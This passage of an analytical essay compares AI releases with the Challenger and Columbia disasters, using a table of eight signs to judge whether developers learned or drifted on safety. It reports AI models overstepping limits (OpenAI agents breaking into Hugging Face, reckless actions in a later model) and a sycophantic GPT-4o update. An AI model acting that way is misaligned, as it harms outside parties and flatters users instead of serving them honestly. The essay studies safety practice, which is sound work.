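A lack of objections is not reassuring. Before Challenger, booster engineers wrote increasingly worried memos. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found no similar series of memos about foam, although engineers had watched it strike the shuttle for two decades. Dissent can mislead too, because someone in a large company will oppose almost any release. Objections are most informative when they change the outcome, as when OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns.

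### The signs in three cases

The table applies the eight signs to the GPT-4o update of April 2025, the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from the public. Each entry shows whether a sign points to learning or drift, or "Unknown" if public evidence cannot show which.

| Sign | GPT-4o update | Hugging Face incident | Mythos Preview restriction |
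|---|---|---|---|
| Change follows safety evidence | Learning: behaviour problems could block a launch afterwards | Learning: stricter monitoring followed the break-in | Learning: the model's hacking ability prompted the restriction |
| Criterion precedes the result | Drift: no release test for sycophancy | Mixed: agents had to stay isolated, but any criteria for restarting tests are not public | Unknown: no published rule appears to have required the restriction |
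| Burden of proof is on those who want to proceed | Drift: testers' doubts lost to favourable numbers | Drift in June; learning since, through the 30-minute rule | Learning: the public had to wait for a safer version |
| Cause is understood | Drift at launch; a partial diagnosis afterwards | Drift at the July restart; a fuller diagnosis afterwards | Unknown: how well Anthropic could predict the ability |
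| Tolerance tightens with capability and use | Drift: checks had not kept up with personal use | Drift before; learning since, as monitoring rises with capability | Learning: a more capable model got tighter access |
| Waivers expire | Unknown: no waiver is public | Unknown: no formal acceptance of the violations is public | Not applicable: Anthropic went beyond its rules |
| Recurring flaws have deadlines | Unknown: OpenAI had no release test to compare earlier updates | Drift: violations in May, June and July, with no known deadline | Mixed: safeguards followed for hacking, but reckless actions recurred in Mythos 5 |
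| Dissent can stop a launch | Drift: testers' doubts reached the decision and did not stop it | Unknown: whether anyone objected in June | Unknown: no internal debate is public |

Adding up the entries would be misleading because the signs overlap. The testers' doubts about GPT-4o, for example, count under both burden of proof and dissent. The order of events is more informative. In both OpenAI cases, most signs of drift appeared before the failure and most signs of learning after it, as is normal in trial and error. Anthropic acted before any known disaster, but apparently had no rule requiring it to do so again.

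OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year before its apology. Measuring sycophancy in each would help fill one of the gaps. Filling in most of the unknown entries about waivers and dissent would require internal records.

### Hindsight, staging and uneven learning

Anyone who works backwards from a disaster will find warnings. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board rejected Feynman's comparison to Russian roulette for this reason. A person playing that game knows death may be imminent, whereas NASA's staff judged one launch at a time and thought each decision correct. The mixed, weak and routine signals Vaughan describes also looked alarming only afterwards.

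The objection is strongest when someone uses the signs to predict a disaster. Suppose a sign appears before 80% of disastrous releases but also before 60% of harmless ones, and 1% of releases are disastrous. Seeing the sign then raises the chance of disaster only from 1% to about 1.3%. Nobody knows the real figures for AI, because nobody has applied the signs systematically to releases that went well.

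Drift is a change in what an organization accepts, and it can occur without an accident. An analyst can reduce the effect of hindsight by reading only documents that predate the outcome, examining flaws that caused no harm as well as those that did, and publishing a judgement about a current release before anyone knows its outcome. The analyst should also state in advance what evidence would count against drift. A good candidate is a developer stopping a release, despite pressure to ship, under a criterion it published a year earlier. Without such a standard, the analyst could dismiss a harmless release as luck and treat a harmful one as proof of drift.

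A second objection is that developers can fake the signs. They could write criteria that every model will pass, renew waivers automatically and answer every dissenter with the same paragraph. NASA's recovery from the Columbia accident shows that even sincere compliance can go wrong. In observations published by SpaceRef in 2005, members of the task group that checked NASA's preparations to fly again said the agency might have made a mistake by endorsing all of the Board's return-to-flight recommendations before assessing what they would involve. They warned that when mandatory achievements later become "goals", "it sends a strong message to everyone that nothing is mandatory".

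Signs of learning are harder to fake when they cost the developer money. Halting a training run or delaying a product loses money whatever the developer's motives, while a new committee may cost very little. Outside checks help if the developer does not control their scope. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI limited the outside review of the break-in to one week in July, which left out the earlier warnings. OpenAI may have chosen that week because the main events fell within it. Even a strict rule published for show can have some value, because regulators and the company's own staff can hold the company to it.

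The third objection is that one company can learn about one flaw while drifting on another. This is true, so the signs apply to individual flaws and not to a company as a whole. An overall verdict on OpenAI or Anthropic would leave out half of its record. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself permission to relax some safeguards if a rival lacked them, and within weeks it tightened its rules on model behaviour. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and in April it withheld Mythos Preview.

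Caution about one danger can increase the pressure to tolerate another. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's delays over cracked parts had left no slack before its space station deadline, so managers had less room to stop and find out why the foam kept coming off.
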